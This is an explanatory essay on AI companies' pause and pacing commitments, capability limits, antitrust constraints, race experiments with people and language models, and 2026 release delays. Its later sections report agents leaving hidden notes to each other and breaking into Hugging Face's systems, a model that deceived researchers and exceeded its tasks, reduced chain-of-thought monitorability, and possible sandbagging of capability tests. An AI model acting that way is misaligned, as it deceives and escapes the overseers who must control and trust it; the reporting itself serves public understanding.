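A penalty can make the promise more believable if it is large enough. Suppose breaking a promise to wait would earn the developer $2 billion, and outsiders had a 50 percent chance of noticing. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to remove the temptation. Fines under state law are far too small, so most of the penalty has to come from damage to the developer's reputation with customers, staff and governments.

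A promise can change how a company behaves even if the company is free to revise it. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says building these filters required help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy got them to cooperate. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The target was ambitious but achievable, which may be why the company met it rather than changing it.

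### The dispute over Anthropic's pause promise

The policy that replaced Anthropic's pause promise in February 2026 combines a few unconditional plans, some promises that depend on what rivals do, and a good deal of disclosure.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic could not meet the highest safeguard levels alone. It cited a RAND report that found the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

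Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that competition was a reason not to make promises alone. Karnofsky went further and denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies not far behind Anthropic would see a pause by it as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, a company that made an unconditional promise would lose ground to its rivals without slowing them down.

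Karnofsky also thinks the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment, because staff had a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold if that conclusion would force the company to stop for years. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the policy.

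People who had relied on the promise were angry. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times compared the policy to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

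Other critics attacked the reasoning. One pointed out that a careful developer becomes less careful when it drops its restrictions to keep up with a reckless rival, which weakens the argument that the world needs it at the frontier. Another questioned Karnofsky's claim that regulation was nowhere near requiring pauses, citing Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice. But signatories to the Code define acceptable risk for themselves, so it cannot fully replace a strict company promise.

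Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They prefer the third option because they consider it the most honest. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

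That reasoning depends on the forecast behind it. If there was a real chance that Anthropic would have paused, the change gave that up. Williams and Freund note that a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies deployment anyway would not. Karnofsky expects that in the current climate a pause would mostly make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. There is no test case from before the change that could settle this disagreement.

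Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will cite Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own promises, without adopting its Risk Reports or its public roadmap of safety goals. They also think Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

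Lost trust makes later promises less effective. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a conditional promise works if the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the developer will keep it. If an earlier reversal cuts that estimate to 30 percent, the same promise no longer works, even if the developer now means it.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This commitment depends on a belief that outsiders cannot observe, although it sounds unconditional. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without that argument, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, and therefore when it ought to stop.

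### Proposals to slow down together

A joint commitment could avoid the main drawback of pausing alone. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants to give companies time to align their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm the results, without stopping training.

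His November essay turns these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law could bind rivals that would never join a voluntary agreement. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

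The US government has so far chosen something close to self-policing. At the end of September, President Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight of frontier models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is only morally binding, it may help companies that already want to be careful, but it gives reckless ones little reason to change.

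On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies could advance quickly up to each limit, which a speed limit would prevent, and move past it as soon as their safeguards were ready, rather than waiting out a fixed pause.

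### What a capability limit would have to measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a shared measure eight days earlier. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

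Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

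The measure is attractive because it gives one number, it is available before a company has turned the model into a product, and OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. But Kaplan raised two objections on 4 December. One was that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. If the same model had a loss of 0.74 on one company's code and 0.80 on another's, a rule against models with a loss below 0.76 would stop it at the first company and allow it at the second.

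Kaplan also objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. A limit based on loss would treat them as equal. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

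A common test could solve the first problem. An independent body could write new code, keep it secret and measure every company's models on it. Solving the second would require testing the finished system with the tools and computing power it would have in use. Even these tests would need protection against cheating. Companies normally want high scores, but under a limit they would benefit from low ones, so a company might submit an early version of its model or leave out the tools that make it most capable.

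Evaluators would therefore have to check more than a score:

- They would need records of computing power and training runs, to make sure that a company had no stronger model in reserve.
- They would have to apply one standard to every company's safeguards, or each company could declare its own milestone met.
- They would have to keep the monitoring lag short enough for pacing to last.

The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's post proposes embedded evaluators. METR and other groups that work with several companies could run the same tests at each one and report only whether that company was within the limit. This would show whether rivals were complying, but not whether the limit was low enough to be safe.

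### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree to slow down may also break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break this section, because it has made no agreement. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly is much riskier legally, even if its purpose is safety.

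Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September over this kind of agreement. Their complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance, and it cites no leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

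These are allegations, and praising a rival's essay is not obviously a binding agreement. But the case shows that the more clearly a developer makes a conditional promise, such as "we stop if you do", the more its statement resembles an offer. Even asking for permission can count against a company. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and the complaint cites this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

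Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Courts allow many kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", by which they weigh how an agreement helps and harms competition. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that courts may also weigh benefits unrelated to competition, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

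Most of the experts in that collection oppose a formal exemption, partly because industries have used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards before, but many would welcome guidance. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

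| What companies might do | Likely risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each sets its own limit independently | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Share safety techniques and reports of accidents | Fairly low, if they do not also share launch plans or prices |
| Develop common tests through a standards body | Moderate, depending on whether the tests exclude competitors |
| Jointly ask for regulation | Low, and the plaintiffs in the September case do not object to it |
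| Agree on release dates, speeds or capability limits | High without government backing |

Government backing will be hard to get. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and recommend structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

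EU competition law also bans agreements that restrict competition, so a US waiver would not remove the legal risk for companies that operate in Europe. A legal requirement that applied to every company would be safer than a private agreement, because no company would need its rivals' consent.

### Four tests of a good commitment

Suppose a developer writes: "If outside evaluators find that our system can break into a well-defended network without help in at least 5 of 20 attempts, we will not release it until they have tested our safeguards. Our independent trustees must approve the release. If we break this promise, we forfeit $3 billion held by a third party. We will review the terms on 1 June, and any weakening will take effect 90 days after we announce it."

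The trigger is observable because evaluators can count successful attacks, whereas they could argue for months about whether a system poses a "serious risk". The trigger should also allow for uncertainty about safety. If the evaluators think the system may be underperforming, the developer could promise to treat an inconclusive result as a failure. A conditional promise needs a second trigger about the rival, and it should state what the developer will do if nobody can find out how careful the rival is.

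The promise also names the trustees who must approve a release. Their pay should not depend on the company's sales, and they need to see the evaluators' full report. If executives alone can decide that the trigger does not apply, the trustees' approval adds very little.

A developer that broke its promise would lose the $3 billion deposit if outsiders detected the violation. In the example, an early release would earn $2 billion, so the deposit would deter the developer if detection were at least 67 percent likely. Few companies would risk that much money, but they could start with a smaller deposit or write the promise into contracts with customers. A government could also make the promise enforceable by law.

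The review date limits how far the developer can fall behind its rivals. It also gives the developer a regular chance to correct a badly chosen threshold. The 90 days' notice matters just as much, because a rival considering its own pause can rely on the promise for at least that long. The developer should be able to strengthen its safeguards immediately, but weaken them only after the notice period.

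## How people and companies have decided in practice

Companies seldom publish how they weighed a rival's progress against the dangers of their own system. Two studies, one with human players and one with AI models, recorded every choice in a simplified race. They provide more detail than outsiders have about actual release decisions, but they are less realistic.

### A race between human players

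*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment that recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

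The table shows what a player earned per round, in points worth 2 pence each.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

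These rules imply the following average earnings in a nine-round race.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, pairs of players who always chose Safe did far better than pairs who always chose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who never made one. Even in the 90 percent group, choosing Unsafe in one round out of nine carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

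From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. People in the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically, even though a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 33 percent chance of losing everything in the 60 percent group and 51 percent in the 90 percent group.

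The researchers had wrongly predicted that the higher of these two risks would make people more careful. They had also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group only after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups.

### How players responded to their rivals

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

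The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the main analysis found that a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.8. A second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, put the figure at 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

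The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the model. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

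These results may not apply to a real release, because the players knew the exact formula for the risk of a setback and saw their rival's move, progress and accumulated risk after each round. In a real release, a developer's two main uncertainties are how large the risk is and what its rivals are doing.

Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment can't show how people weigh their own gains against harm to customers or the public. Everyone had a rival, so it can't show how much more safely people would have chosen without one. The players were competing for a few pounds, without a board, a safety team or a reputation to protect.

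The results fit the stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching the other. If companies respond to each other as these players did, one company's visible carelessness or care could lead others to act the same way. But the researchers did not control the rivals' moves, so the experiment cannot prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, which shares two authors with the human experiment, reported how seven AI models played the same game. Each model played both companies, and the researchers compared 60 records per model with 340 from people.

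| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Mostly safe at every level of risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Its rival's last move was the best predictor of its choices, as with people |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No steady response to risk |
| People | 56% | Wide variety of strategies |
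| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Always unsafe at the lowest risk, 54% unsafe at the highest |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% unsafe at the lowest risk, 63% at the highest |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Always unsafe at the lowest risk, 70% unsafe at the highest |

GPT-5.4-nano played differently from people, although its average was close to theirs. The researchers grouped similar records and found 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two of the patterns.

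The models' choices also depended heavily on how the prompt described the company's executive. Changing the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 82 points for Claude Opus 5. Among people, however, the average rate stayed between 49 and 62 percent, whatever their willingness to take risks.

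This matters if a company asks a model whether to release a system. If an executive writes "we are a bold company" in the prompt, the model may give bolder advice. The advice may also depend as much on which model the company uses as on the facts of the case. If several rivals consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas a varied group of people would probably disagree and notice it.

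The study did not test advice directly, since the models played as companies. Most were small, cheap models, and stronger ones are now available. The study tested understanding of the game in depth only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Today's best models would surely do better at the arithmetic, but they would not necessarily be less sensitive to the description of the executive.

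A company that uses a model for advice can easily check for this problem by asking the same question several times with different descriptions of the company, swapping the labels on the options, and trying models from more than one developer. If the recommendation changes even though the facts are the same, the company should not rely on it.

### Two early decisions to wait

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It therefore worried less about what Claude itself might do than about how rivals might respond. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

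Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first, and OpenAI started the chatbot race anyway. The decision may still have been right, because an earlier launch might have started the race several months sooner. But the case shows that one company's restraint may not hold off a race for long when a rival is close behind. The explanation for the decision comes from Anthropic itself, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if Claude had come out first.

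In the second case, OpenAI postponed the launch of an open-weight model in July 2025, about a week before the planned release. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", and did not know how long they would take, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

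OpenAI's reasons for delaying its open-weight models, called gpt-oss, concerned the models and not competitors. It published them in August 2025, after a delay of only weeks. The delay fits the theory of option value, under which waiting is worth more when a decision is irreversible. But a company might also postpone a launch because the product isn't ready, and an outsider could not have told from the announcement which reason applied.

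### OpenAI's delay of Astra

By August 2026, OpenAI had strong evidence that its safeguards could fail. Its agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI did not know about, and had then broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced new security rules, according to Fortune (2026). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". His company was the victim of the attack, so his criticism is more independent than OpenAI's account.

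On 7 August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios noted that this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks.

OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic had declined to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did this without an agreement among the companies to slow down, and it had little reason to expect Anthropic, its closest competitor, or its other rivals to wait. Axios also reported that some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

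OpenAI delayed the model only briefly, releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it would slow the release. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

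The extra time did not solve every problem. One new security measure was closer monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a task. But according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor this way. The company also described the model as better aligned. If so, it may misbehave less often, but staff may find it harder to notice when it does.

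Anthropic's response is harder to interpret. By 2 September it had disclosed temporary changes to its pace of development, according to Fortune (2026). It might have been following OpenAI, as players in the experiment tended to follow each other. It might also have been reacting to the unsanctioned actions of its Mythos 5. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

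### OpenAI's halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

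These faults are especially dangerous in a system meant to work alone. If it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, the user may not find out in time to stop it.

OpenAI probably lost less by holding back this model than it would have by holding back a new flagship. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only the week before. It also kept launching products, so holding back one model did not stop the spread of autonomous agents. On 29 September, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026), it added a description of "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to that model's safety documentation.

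By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second in the Intelligence Index. Halting GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not stop the company from competing. The ranking measures capability, not whether OpenAI fixed the faults that led it to halt the earlier model. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's beliefs about its rivals influenced the decision to halt.

Independent experts welcomed the halt but had little evidence to judge it by. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said it was unclear from the available information how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli added that tests of one agent may miss what happens when many agents interact. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training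 a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

The public knows that OpenAI stopped a release and roughly what went wrong, but not how often the failures occurred, how serious they were, or what result would have been good enough. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied a strict standard or stopped a model that no company would have released.

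### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

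The 14-day wait gives staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Smaller research projects and sales of existing models continue during the training delay. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and led the Intelligence Index, so it could pause new releases without immediately falling behind in public rankings.

Anthropic's six-week training delay may have only a tiny direct effect on the speed of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress on smaller experiments and its rivals can keep training. But the estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody has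 yet been able to compare it with what happened.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it hardly slows the field. In the earlier total-risk calculation, waiting helped mainly because the developer made its own system safer. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the gain could be much larger than that from the 2 to 3 days alone. If it fixes little, the delay will achieve almost nothing, except perhaps to influence others.

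It is too early to see such an influence. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on the same day, so its proposal is weak evidence that it was responding to Anthropic. Anthropic was risking part of a small lead, with US rivals close behind. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its reasons. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is independent evidence that the company had reason to worry, but not that six weeks is the right length of delay.

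### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No company is documented as having invoked its competitor clause in any of these decisions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld models or added protections instead of lowering them.

Other companies or releases could still provide an example. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not used it. Under Anthropic's and Meta's policies, a rival's conduct can change what the company must do without the company invoking anything, so the lack of an announcement from either is very weak evidence that competition has not affected its safeguards.

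### Why a few cases cannot prove a rule right

A good outcome doesn't show that a decision was good. If a company makes five releases, each with an independent 2 percent risk of catastrophe, there is a 90 percent chance that all five go well. If the risk were only 0.5 percent each, the chance would be 98 percent. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from five uneventful releases about whether the company followed the riskier policy or the safer one.

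The public also sees a biased selection of decisions. Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety, particularly when customers and investors are worried, and to keep quiet about cutting testing short to beat a rival. The known cases may therefore make the industry look more careful than it is.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had chosen differently. To judge whether OpenAI was right to delay Astra by four weeks, an outsider would need to know what attackers would have done with the model in August and whether rivals would have hurried in response. The four 2026 cases, counting Anthropic's changes of pace in the summer, are also not independent tests. They involve two companies over four months, when both were preparing to sell shares and were under scrutiny after the same series of incidents. A rule that suited them might fail for a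 smaller developer, or for the same companies under less scrutiny.
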